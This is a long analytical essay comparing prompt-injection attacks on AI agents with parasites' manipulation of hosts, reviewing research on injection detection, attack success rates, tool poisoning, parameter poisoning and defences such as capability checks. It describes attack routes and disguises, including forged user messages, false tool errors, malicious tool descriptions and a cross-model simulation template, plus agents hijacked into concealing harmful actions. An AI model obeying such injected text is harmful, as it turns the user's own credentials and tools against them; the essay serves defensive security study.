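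Although the researchers call what they detect "task drift", their method shows only that the model has encountered an instruction, not that the instruction has redirected it. A related measure they built from the same activations was about as high when the model ignored the planted instruction as when it carried it out. The method does seem to respond to more than a change of subject. In one test, classifiers trained on the later layers distinguished a question written as a request to the model from the same question written as a natural part of the prose.

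Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found the same kind of signal in agents. They trained probes on eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, during simulated tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The probes scored from 0.93 to 0.98 on kinds of attack, tasks and developer instructions that were not in their training data. The researchers then searched for injections that hijacked two of the models, and the probes still detected these almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 and 0.992. An agent's hidden states can therefore clearly indicate that a tool result contains an injection even while the agent follows it. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap".

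Ye and colleagues write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. If this strongest version of role confusion were literally true, a simple probe probably could not find injections so reliably. The two results can be reconciled, because activations carry many kinds of information at once. A model might represent the planted command as user-like and also represent that something odd has appeared in a tool result. A successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract this information, and the model may make little use of it when it chooses an action.

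### Changing the outcome from inside

Planted text reaches the next action through attention, so attention is an obvious place to look for the cause. *Attention Tracker* (2024) reports a "distraction effect" in which attention at the last token before the reply shifts from the original instruction to the injected one. Attacks tend to be more successful when this shift is larger. This is again a correlation, and attention can be a misleading guide to what a text does. *Important: You should give me full credits!* (2026) studied injections in student work marked by a language model and compared three warnings meant to protect the model. A warning that received more attention did not necessarily protect it better.

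Blocking the model's attention to the planted text is a better test because it gives causal evidence. *IterInject* (2026) did this for 28 successful attacks on the model Qwen3.5-27B, in one group of layers at a time. Blocking attention in the middle-to-late layers reversed 32% of the attacks, compared with 14% in the early layers and 11% in the last ones. But the sample is small, so the difference between the middle-to-late and early layers is only five attacks, and most attacks still succeeded whichever group was blocked.

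Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence in *Heads of Security* that attention matters. Attention runs in many parallel units called heads. The researchers gave each head a few adjustable settings that scale its attention to trusted and untrusted text, which the surrounding program labels for the model. For the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, this added only 46,080 numbers and left the rest of the model unchanged. Training these settings cut the success rate of the strongest automated attacker they tested from 99% to 1%. In a second model, the planted text also scored lower on Userness, as we would expect from role confusion.

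The learned settings made most heads attend less to untrusted text, but made a minority attend to it more. When the researchers kept only the settings of that minority, the second model flagged 28% of the injections in its email summaries, compared with 11% for the unmodified model. This suggests that detecting an injection and following it depend partly on different heads, which would help to explain how an agent can do both.

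Two further studies overwrote the activations directly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, gave models the role of a customer-service assistant and sent them messages that tried to make them abandon it. They averaged the activations from runs in which a model resisted, then wrote this average into runs in which it was complying, one layer at a time. In their main model, which has 36 layers, this did little in the first half, even though a probe could detect the attack from the first layer. At layer 24, it turned about 90% of compliant runs into refusals, far more than random changes of the same size did. The peak effect in the main tests ranged from 77% to 92%.

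Their results weaken as conditions get closer to those of a real agent. The effect fell to about 12% on more varied attacks from public collections. When the instructions were hidden in retrieved documents, the average from resistant runs worked no better than random noise. A small pilot with a cleaner average reversed 95% of such attacks, so the problem may be the average they used. But changing a single position also failed to control agents that work in several steps, and it had less effect on models that reason before they answer.

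Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, compared the activations of hijacked and resistant agent runs in AgentDojo to find the direction in which they differed, then reduced the activations along that direction in new runs. In 96 runs of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 84% of the time without this change. The success rate fell to 31% when the change was made at the last token before the action and to 28% when it was made at the planted text. Making the change at a random token had almost no effect. This is about as close as the field has come to the wasp experiments, because the researchers stopped most of the hijackings by changing the activations along one identified direction at one position.

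Yu and colleagues also tested role confusion by finding a direction that separates instructions from data and making the same kind of change along it. In simple constructed tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 26%. In 240 AgentDojo runs set in a workplace chat service, it had almost no effect, while using the direction taken from hijacked runs lowered the rate from 35% to 21%. Their measure of role is not the same as Userness, and changing a single direction is a crude intervention, so these results don't refute Ye and colleagues, but they leave the central causal claim unproven for realistic agents. Even the direction taken from hijacked runs, when learned from chat messages, did little against injections in other kinds of tool output or in stored memory.

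### How much the attacker has to specify

An attacker needs to specify little of the harmful act, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agent has ten tools, one of which moves money between numbered accounts. That tool takes three whole numbers from 1 to 100: the account to pay from, the account to pay into and the amount. The attacker wants one particular transfer.

Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits of information. Choosing the tool therefore takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and choosing each of the three numbers takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The total is roughly 23 bits, slightly less than a computer normally uses to store the word "cat".

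The injected text can be short because the agent formats the call, uses the user's credentials, looks up whatever it needs first, retries after errors, and writes the user a normal-looking summary. If the agent was already going to make a transfer and the attacker wants to change only the destination, 6.6 bits are enough. An email address that includes twelve random letters needs more, about 56 bits for those letters alone, but that is still tiny compared with a program that could run someone's mailbox.

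The attacker also has to get the agent to act on the tool name and three numbers, which can't hijack it just by appearing on a web page. Abdelnabi and colleagues divide an injection into a payload, the instruction itself, and a trigger, the build-up that gives the model a reason to follow it. The trigger usually takes more bits than the payload. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter, so a paragraph of 300 letters contains around 300 bits, more than ten times what the transfer itself requires.

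Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured how much wording matters. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent running on the older model GPT-4o-mini faced four versions of an injection that asked for the same action with the same target. A plain request succeeded in 25% of the scenarios, and a version that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 75%. Rashidi reports no statistically significant differences, but compared each version only with one that claimed authority, which succeeded in 60%. If the same test is applied to the lowest and highest rates, 5 and 15 successes out of 20, chance alone would produce so large a gap about 0.4% of the time. Choosing these two after seeing the results overstates the evidence somewhat, but wording probably does have an effect.

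Even a paragraph-long injection is a narrow intervention. It carries a few hundred bits, which is well over 23 but very little compared with the behaviour it sets off.

### How often agents obey

The best evidence on how often injections succeed comes from a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, in which 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised the competition and offered $40,000 in prizes. Several companies whose models were tested helped design the scenarios, but participants saw the models only under random names.

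An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. The second condition reflects the fact that few users read the log of tool calls. Each harmful action was close to the agent's task. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might insert a security hole instead.

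The concealment rule makes the headline rates lower than the rates of hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the rule in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, rarely took the action, and when it did, its reply met the rule about a quarter of the time. The hijacking rates are the relevant ones for some attacks, because an attacker who empties an account in one step may not care whether the user finds out a minute later.

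The low success rates per attempt also understate the risk because they include a lot of trial and error. Of roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one successful attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They found one against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Agents that called ordinary tools were the easiest to hijack, at 4.8% of attempts, followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

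More capable models were not clearly safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rate against each model with the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same science score, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) summarises this as "Smarter ≠ safer", which is a little too strong. With only 13 models, the data are compatible with anything from greater capability making models substantially safer to it making them slightly less safe. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better, with attackers succeeding in 1.3% of attempts on Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. The safest conclusion is that how a company trains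 its models matters more than their general ability.

The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. These models came from different companies, so the shared weakness probably comes from something they have in common, such as training to follow instructions. But participants could also reuse a successful attack on another model, which makes the attacks look more transferable than they would if each model had faced separate attackers.

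Newer models resist the old attacks better. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added for the repeat test, followed 16% of them, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers improve too. In October 2026, Shilov and colleagues reported that an automated attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 36% of the time on a test where the standard injections never worked.

### Where the text appears

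In the competition, the planted text was always in material the agent was about to read. Real attackers can't count on this, because an agent may finish its task before it opens the page or file they control. In a study of 460 trials, Rashidi tested how much this matters by placing the injection in the result of one of the first five tool calls, with 20 scenarios for each position. Every task required three tools in a row, so an agent could finish without making the fourth or fifth call.

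With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 60% of scenarios when the text was in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and none in the fourth or fifth. The rate fell mainly because the agent had usually finished before it reached text placed in the second result or later. It reached the text in only 7 of 20 scenarios at the second position and 7 of 20 at the third. Among the scenarios in which the agent did reach the text, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. The agent may also become harder to redirect once it is under way, but these samples are too small to show it.

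Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the injection at any position. It resisted in some cases, but it also made fewer tool calls and so often never encountered the text.

Rashidi suggests cleaning the first tool result, since 12 of the 18 successful attacks came from it. This might help an agent that does short tasks, but it would be much less help to an email assistant that reads twenty messages before writing a summary, because any of them could contain the injection.

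## Whether the comparison is sound

The case for comparing prompt injection with host manipulation is an argument by analogy:

1. The victim's abilities stay intact, and the attacker or parasite redirects them.
2. The influence enters through a channel that the victim can't close without losing its function.
3. The sender gains, and the victim or its owner pays.
4. So a classification or a defence from one field is worth testing in the other.

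The comparison is used only to justify running an experiment, so nobody has to show that a cockroach and an email assistant work alike. But engineers can expect a host's defence to carry over to agents only if the reason it works in the host also holds for agents. Hosts and agents can share many other features and still differ in that respect.

### Intact abilities

An injected agent keeps its abilities, since the planted text doesn't change the model's weights. It is harder to tell whether a parasite's host keeps its abilities, because the parasite also feeds on the host, which may behave differently just because it is hungry.

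Hafer and Milinski tested this possibility in sticklebacks carrying the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*. In *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism of host manipulation* (2015), they paired parasites whose interests could conflict, which let them separate direct control of the fish from the effect of lost energy. The results favoured lost energy as the explanation, and a further experiment with hungry and well-fed fish supported it. A hungry stickleback can still swim and hunt, so the tapeworm redirects intact abilities, though it needs no specialised signal to do so.

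Starks (2026) goes further in *Zombies without puppeteers*, arguing that biologists should begin by assuming "passive manipulation", in which infection triggers a response the host already has and the parasite happens to benefit. The paper's example is *Xenos vesparum*, an insect that lives inside paper wasps. Infected workers abandon their nests, gather in groups, survive the winter and later join established colonies, where the parasite can infect the young. Uninfected females sometimes do each of these things too.

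Starks's laboratory had implanted 2 mm pieces of sterile nylon in the abdomens of healthy workers to measure the burden of an immune response. It then took two workers from each of 13 nests, implanted one and only handled the other. Six of the 13 implanted wasps deserted, compared with 1 of the 13 handled ones. The sample is small (a two-sided exact test on these counts, ignoring the pairing, gives p = 0.07), and Starks presents the result as a source of hypotheses. Still, any effect of the nylon on desertion could not have come from chemical control of the wasp.

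If Starks is right, the host supplies even more of the behaviour than the usual accounts suggest, which supports the argument. But a parasite that triggers a stock response gets only that response. Nylon can make a wasp leave its nest, for example, but doesn't control where it goes. An attacker has to specify the behaviour but can request anything the agent's tools allow. Parasites therefore show how little input can set off a complex behaviour, but they are a poor guide to the range of what an attacker can request.

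### Chemistry and signals

An email assistant has to read email. The equivalent for a cockroach is less obvious because it is inside the body. A cockroach couldn't walk without nerve cells that respond to chemical messengers, though it has no use for an opening through which wasps can sting it. A caterpillar likewise depends on its moulting hormone.

The claim about channels holds for these animals, but in a different place. Venom bypasses everything the cockroach might use to judge a message. The equivalent attack on an agent would be to edit the model's activations directly, which researchers do in the laboratory but an outsider who can only email the agent can't. Most of the best-known manipulative parasites use chemistry of this kind, which is the most serious weakness in the comparison.

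Some parasites of birds and ants offer a closer match. Cloutier (2013), in a review of the book *Host manipulation by parasites*, describes how a cuckoo chick gets adults of another species to feed it by using the same signals as their own chicks, an open mouth and begging calls, and sometimes exaggerating them. The mouth markings of *Vidua* finch chicks closely match those of their hosts' young. Ants recognise colony members by chemical codes and set patterns of behaviour, and the beetles, caterpillars and other intruders that live in ant nests have to break these codes before the workers will tolerate and care for them.

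A bird has to respond to open mouths or its own young will starve, and the cuckoo imitates that signal. This resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found in language models, where text that sounds like a user can pass for the user's even when its tags show that it came from elsewhere. Cloutier notes that the intruders in ant nests aren't strictly parasites, because they have no permanent contact with a host, but for a comparison with agents, how they get accepted matters more than their classification. The jewel wasp is a good example of a narrow intervention, but cuckoos and nest intruders better illustrate how a receiver comes to accept a false message.

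The agent's channel is also not entirely fixed. An email assistant has to read emails, but its developers can prevent what it reads from directly triggering a payment.

### Who gains and who pays

Biologists often assume, without measuring it, that a parasite benefits from manipulating its host. *Tales from the crypt* (Weinersmith, Liu and colleagues, 2017) criticises this and reports a case in which the researchers measured the benefit. The crypt gall wasp grows up in a chamber inside an oak stem. When another wasp, *Euderus set*, parasitises it, the gall wasp bores a hole in the wall, plugs the hole with its head and dies. The researchers showed experimentally that this benefits *E. set*, which otherwise has to dig its own way out.

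In other cases, the host may gain as well. Crickets that carry a hairworm enter water, where the worm leaves to breed. Cloutier suggests that the cricket might be bathing to get rid of the worm, since the cricket sometimes survives. Heil (2016) writes in *Host Manipulation by Parasites: Cases, Patterns, and Remaining Doubts* that researchers still debate how often manipulation really occurs.

Prompt injection is simpler in this respect, because the planted text usually shows what the attacker wants, even in the many cases where the attacker gains nothing.

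A parasite harms the host it manipulates, but a prompt injection harms the agent's user rather than the agent, and this difference affects defence. A manipulated host often leaves fewer offspring, so natural selection favours hosts that resist. When an agent is hijacked, the user loses money, while the developer who could have prevented it may lose only some reputation. No process like natural selection gives agents defences, so they get them only if someone chooses to pay for them.

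### Engineers, attackers and evolution

Evolution has to improve an animal while it goes on living and breeding. Del Giudice (2019) discusses metabolic, computational and ecological constraints on the countermeasures that hosts can evolve against parasites that manipulate them. Developers are also constrained, mainly by cost and speed, but they can divide an agent's work between models. For instance, they can have one model do the reading and another use the tools, which has no obvious equivalent in a cockroach. The absence of a defence in nature is therefore very weak evidence about whether it would work in software.

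Hosts are also not a good example of security for engineers to copy, because they may be losing to their parasites. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* reports that biologists know of many more cases in which parasites manipulate insects than in which insects protect themselves through their behaviour. This may be partly because manipulation has been a fruitful subject for research. But parasites often have larger populations, shorter generations and higher mutation rates than their hosts, so they can usually adapt faster.

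Attackers on software have an even larger advantage because they can plan. A parasite lineage changes through random variation, and each new variant has to survive. A human or AI attacker can read a refusal, work out what caused it and try something unrelated a few minutes later. A type of defence that has held against parasites for a million years could therefore fail against such an attacker within hours. Biological failures are a safer guide than successes. If random variation has repeatedly got round a type of defence, an attacker who can plan will probably get round it too. This inference does not hold if the defence failed because of a limitation peculiar to the animal, such as a small brain.

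Finally, most injections don't reproduce, although a few copy themselves from one agent to another. Much of parasitology concerns reproduction. For example, a parasite that takes more from its host may reproduce more, unless the host dies before the parasite can spread. The creators of the fake documentation page with the $3 licence key face no such trade-off, because they can make another page whatever happens to the victim. Attackers do reuse wording that works, which is a form of selection, but they can also discard it and start again. Theories about how parasites become more or less harmful over time therefore explain little about prompt injection.

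### The confused deputy

Computer security already has an explanation for attacks like these. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the nearly true story of a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a statistics file. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to it because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

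The compiler worked as written, but it held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file could not provide one for it.

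An agent that holds a user's payment credentials and reads a stranger's web page is in a similar position. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats indirect injection as a way to bypass authorisation and argues that the damage depends on how much authority the agent has at the time of the attack. On this view, filtering out malicious text leaves the underlying problem of the agent's authority unsolved.

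This account leads directly to a defence. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let the developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether anyone has approved the values in a particular call, such as the account receiving a payment.

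Mellafe Zuvic then built ScopeGate, a program that compares each call with rules that the model can't alter. Two models attempted a fraudulent payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every one. In another test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and revised its approach over 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and all of them failed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate check. An earlier version failed to apply the spending limit when the amount was entered as "not a number". These tests are small and use simulated payments, but they measure both resistance to an adaptive attacker and the effect on legitimate use. Designing them did not require the comparison with parasites.

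A check like this works when someone can list the approved accounts in advance. It helps much less for the user whose assistant marked an email about a deadline as read, because marking email as read is part of the assistant's job. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same instruction to delete a file can be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants done. By their definition, an indirect injection has occurred when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. Applying this definition exactly requires knowing which input caused the action, and the researchers accept that there may be no perfect way to find out.

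An agent therefore differs from a traditional confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the traditional problem is uncertainty about whom the program is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the user intended. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argued that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood and harm of attacks on a language model. He recommended using fixed rules to limit what the system can do, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

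The confused deputy is a better explanation than the parasite comparison of why an injection does damage, and engineers should usually start with it. But it doesn't explain how the deputy becomes confused, or why one wording works and another fails. Biology is more useful here because it has many examples of receivers that act on false signals. Biologists also classify manipulation by what changes in the victim, which may help with attacks that stay within the agent's normal permissions.

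Biologists' experimental controls may be useful too. Starks wants researchers to compare infected wasps with wasps that have only an injury or an inert implant, to separate the parasite's effects from a general response to damage. A test of prompt injection could likewise include irrelevant text as long and strange as the injection, to measure how often an agent goes wrong merely because a tool result contains something odd. A good security researcher could think of this control without reading about wasps, so the value of biology's worked examples depends on whether they lead to tests that people would otherwise have missed.

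### Earlier comparisons

Biologists have their own doubts about the language used to describe parasite manipulation. In *When fiction becomes fact*, Doherty (2020) argues that metaphors from science fiction and words that give parasites human intentions have become more common over two decades and may distort how people understand manipulation. Part of the evidence is weak because Doherty collected news articles by searching for "parasite" together with "manipulation", "mind", "hijack" or "zombie", which was bound to turn up sensational headlines. But the warning doesn't depend on those articles. "Mind control" suggests a controller that steers the victim from moment to moment, and readers can mistake that picture for an explanation when nobody has found the mechanism.

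The warning applies equally to software, where "hijacking" is now a standard term. An attacker who plants text in a web page usually can't see what the agent does next, let alone steer it.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, between agent software and the gene networks that regulate a cell. It likens an agent stuck in a loop to a kind of cancer, and prompt injection to prion disease. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes healthy proteins misfold on contact. Similarly, an injected string corrupts one agent, whose output then corrupts the next.

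The prion comparison fits an injection that spreads between agents, but most injections affect one agent and stop. A prion also carries nothing like the attacker's request, because it passes on only its own shape. Banu bases a proposed remedy on the species barrier, which can stop prions from spreading between animals whose proteins differ. Software would paraphrase or re-encode text passed between agents, so that the injection lost the form it relied on.

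Nothing about prions shows that this would work, because a paraphrased command can still be a command. Some evidence for a related idea comes from language models, not prions. Attacks that used forged reasoning mostly failed once Ye and colleagues had that reasoning rewritten in ordinary prose. That result doesn't validate Banu's software, because its filters mostly strip out markup and standardise characters. These filters are called "denaturation" layers in the software, although Banu points out that prions are notoriously resistant to denaturation.

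Banu also compares the immune system's ability to recognise the body's own cells with trust labels on messages. She proves that if the software assigns each label according to the channel a message came through, no wording in the message can raise its level of trust, because changing the words doesn't change the channel. This theorem is correct and useful, but it doesn't depend on immunology. Banu acknowledges that untrusted text could still confuse the agent. The default settings are also awkward, because they give tool output a higher trust level than the user's own messages. An injection in a tool result would get the higher label unless the system had classified it separately as retrieved text.

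Banu claims only that cells and agents can share a form of organisation without sharing a mechanism. In companion experiments, Banu found that integrity checks restored the stored state in every trial, while injection detection raised few false alarms but missed many attacks. The biological names don't explain this difference, which arises because integrity checks enforce a fixed rule while detection depends on recognising an attack.

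*Persona Parasitology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, deals with a different phenomenon, AI personas that seem to spread between chatbots and their users. It is more careful than most such comparisons because it begins by defining the parasite. It proposes that the parasite is the pattern of information that gets copied, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the pattern harmed users as it spread.

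The post then uses parasitology to predict that different strains of persona should emerge, each suited to its own route of transmission, because parasites tend to specialise in one route. It also sets out what would count against this view. Personas that still looked much alike in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection, and personas that freely mixed routes would make the parasite comparison less useful. These predictions don't apply to ordinary injections, which don't copy themselves, but anyone who borrows from biology could likewise state in advance what would count as failure.

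### From analogy to test

According to Cloutier, the host birds that are best at spotting foreign eggs face the cuckoos that lay the most convincing imitations. Similarly, as filters for prompt injection improve, attackers may replace obvious commands with text that looks like part of the task. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing the attacks that succeed before and after a developer installs a filter. If the successful attacks looked no more like ordinary task text afterwards, the prediction would have failed for injections.

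If a defence resembles something that works in an animal, that is a reason to build a prototype and test it with attacks, but only the results of those tests can justify deploying it.

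## A classification of injection attacks

Five features describe most injection attacks: where the text enters, how it passes as legitimate, what it changes, when it acts and how long it lasts. Each feature suggests a different place to put a defence. An attacker can steal the same file through an email, a tool's description or a note in the agent's memory, and a defence against one of these routes may not stop the other two.

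Manipulative parasites also differ in these five respects, so each question can be illustrated with a biological case as well as a documented attack, though not every biological case adds something a defender could use.

### Where does it enter?

Most of the attacks described so far arrive in tool results, such as emails and web pages, but an agent can also read a stranger's text before it calls any tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each tool has a name and a plain-language description, and the agent's software copies both into the system instructions to show the model which tools are available. Anyone who publishes a tool can therefore write part of those instructions. The company Invariant Labs described attacks by this route in 2025 and called them tool poisoning.

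In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared tool poisoning with attacks by other routes. They altered working tools from a public catalogue to make 405 malicious ones, then ran 2,000 attacks on ten models. Instructions in a tool's description succeeded 20% of the time on average, compared with 46% for tool results disguised as messages from the user.

These averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5 followed instructions in tool descriptions in 49% of attacks but obeyed the fake user in only 0.3%. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 3% and 92%. A developer who tested only tool results would conclude that GPT-5 was almost immune. Some of the difference between the two routes may come from wording, however, because the fake user gave a reason for the request and the tool description did not.

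Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. Weak models are less vulnerable partly because they often can't carry out the attack. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average attack success rate, 20%, but it completed only 34% of the users' tasks. GPT-5 completed 84% of them, and attacks on it succeeded 37% of the time, slightly below the 40% average. The results therefore don't show that a more capable agent has to be less safe.

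The most successful attack in the benchmark added an extra field to a malicious tool's list of arguments, such as one for the name of the model the agent runs on. The agent filled in the field 76.5% of the time. Because the attack contained no command, a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would have little to detect.

Attackers can also inject instructions through configuration files. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and may read other files of preferences and project notes. People share these files in public repositories, and anyone who copies one adopts every instruction in it. Skills, which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of task, carry the same risk. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign, documented by the security company Snyk, in which malicious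 skills altered agents' memory files.

Memory can also be an entry point if an outsider can write to it directly. More often, the injected text arrives in an email or web page and the agent copies it into memory. The email or web page is then the entry point, and the copying belongs under the attack's duration.

A gypsy moth caterpillar swallows baculovirus with the leaves it has to eat, much as an agent takes in an injection with the email it has to read. Defenders learn nothing new from this comparison, because security engineers already list the places where outside data enters a program, and a caterpillar has no equivalent of a tool description.

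### How does it pass as legitimate?

An attacker can forge a role by making the injection look like a message from the user or the developer, claim authority by citing a policy or a manager, or present the injection as a step of the task without claiming any special status. Biology is more helpful here because parasites that live by deception have evolved different ways of deceiving their hosts.

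Some butterfly caterpillars and beetles live in ant nests by passing as members of the colony. The signals they have to imitate are mainly chemical, but *Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics* notes that ants also communicate by sound. *The Pied Piper* reports that a beetle called *Paussus* imitates several of the ants' sounds and gets a different response to each.

A cuckoo chick's call works differently, by faking a need. Times Higher Education reports an experiment in which Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced the brood in a host's nest with a single blackbird chick. The foster parents brought it one chick's share of food. When the researchers also played a recording of a cuckoo chick's call, the parents brought enough for a whole brood. The blackbird looked the same in both tests, so the call must have made the parents behave as if the nest needed more food.

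Prompt injections show the same difference. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the fake user was a forged identity. Another attack forged a need by having the tool falsely report an error and give the harmful action as the way to clear it. The fake documentation page with the $3 licence key also forged a need. Both of the benchmark's attacks arrived in a tool result and asked for the same kinds of harmful action, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the routes. On average the fake user succeeded 46% of the time and the false error 39%, but the order varied by model. The fake user did better against GPT-4o-mini (92% vs 65%), and the false error did better against DeepSeek-V3.1 (85% vs 66%).

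This matters for defence because checking who sent a message can expose a false identity but not a false claim of need. The false error really did come from the tool, so it would pass that check, and the agent would have to find out whether the error was real. The benchmark doesn't draw this distinction and lists both attacks as types of malicious tool response, though a security researcher could have drawn it without knowing about cuckoos.

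The bird studies also suggest that a forged signal has to suit its receiver. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes Horsfield's bronze cuckoo, whose chicks normally sound like the young of the superb fairy-wren. If researchers move a chick to a thornbill's nest, its calls change as it grows until they closely resemble a thornbill's. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that exaggerated calls reduced the care that one uncommon host gave. It also notes that some parasitic chicks use more general calls that work on many hosts. Attackers seem able to use either tailored or general disguises. In the benchmark, success depended heavily on which disguise was used against which model, but in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one template worked on nine models.

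An attacker can forge an identity without using words. In July 2026 the company Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could hijack Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the assistant started certain built-in tasks, including reading the user's email, when it registered a click, without checking that the click was real. Another extension could fake a click in six lines of code. This isn't prompt injection, because nobody planted text for the model to read. It is also easier to fix, because ordinary software can check where a click came from but has no such test for a sentence.

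### What does it change?

An injection can replace the agent's goal, change which tool it chooses, or change one argument of a call that is otherwise correct.

Attackers can influence an agent's choice of tool with very little text. Zhang and colleagues tested one attack in which the malicious tool had almost the same name as a genuine one, and another in which its description began with a sentence praising it. In both, the genuine tool was also available, and the malicious tool returned the same kind of false error when chosen. The attack using praise succeeded 30% of the time, and the one using a similar name succeeded 15% of the time.

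*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "parameter poisoning" for attacks that change only an argument in a tool call, such as the account number in a payment. In the paper's example, the attacker can't alter the protected record that holds the payee's details, but the agent takes the account number from other text that the attacker can write.

The researchers built 144 pairs of test cases, each with a clean and an attacked version of the same task. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 93% of cases with the model Qwen3.6-27B and 58% with GPT-4o. Defences aimed at injected commands helped little. With Qwen, three well-known ones (Sandwiching, Spotlighting and MELON) left the success rate between 69% and 79%. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls. This is meant to detect actions that the user's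 request doesn't explain, but in these attacks the user did ask for the action.

Wang, Ma and colleagues propose a defence called AuthorityFlow, which decides which sources may settle which facts. For a task *T*, a source *r* and a fact *f*, they define

A_T(*r*, *f*) = 1 if *r* is authorised to support *f* under *T*, and 0 otherwise.

A hotel review might be trusted on whether the breakfast is good but not on where to send the deposit. AuthorityFlow sets these permissions before it examines any proposed call. It then traces each of the call's arguments back to the facts it depends on and the text offered as support for them. The call goes ahead only if the text supports each fact and comes from a source permitted to establish it.

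With Qwen, this reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 9%, while utility without an attack fell from 90% to 83%. The check on sources accounted for most of the reduction, since the success rate rose to 62.5% when the researchers removed it. When they instead gave each source a fixed level of trust for every task, attacks still rarely succeeded, but utility fell to 60%, presumably because the same email can be a proper source for one task and an improper one for another. One limit of these results is that the tests used a fixed set of attacks, not adaptive ones. Another is that AuthorityFlow relies on a second language model to do the checking, and the success rate was 24% when the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B for this instead of Qwen.

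The closest biological parallel to parameter poisoning is a reed warbler with a cuckoo in its nest. The warbler finds food and carries it home as it should, but feeds it to the wrong chick. The comparison illustrates the attack vividly but doesn't tell a defender anything new. The categories of goal, tool and argument come from the structure of a tool call, and security researchers found the problem by examining that structure.

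### When does it act?

Some injections act as soon as the agent reads them, while others act only after a later trigger. Among parasites, the lancet liver fluke has one of the best-studied triggers. It makes infected ants climb grass and clamp their jaws on it, usually in the evening and early morning. Biologists long wondered whether the trigger was the time of day, the light, the humidity or the temperature, because these all change together over a normal day and casual observation couldn't separate their effects.

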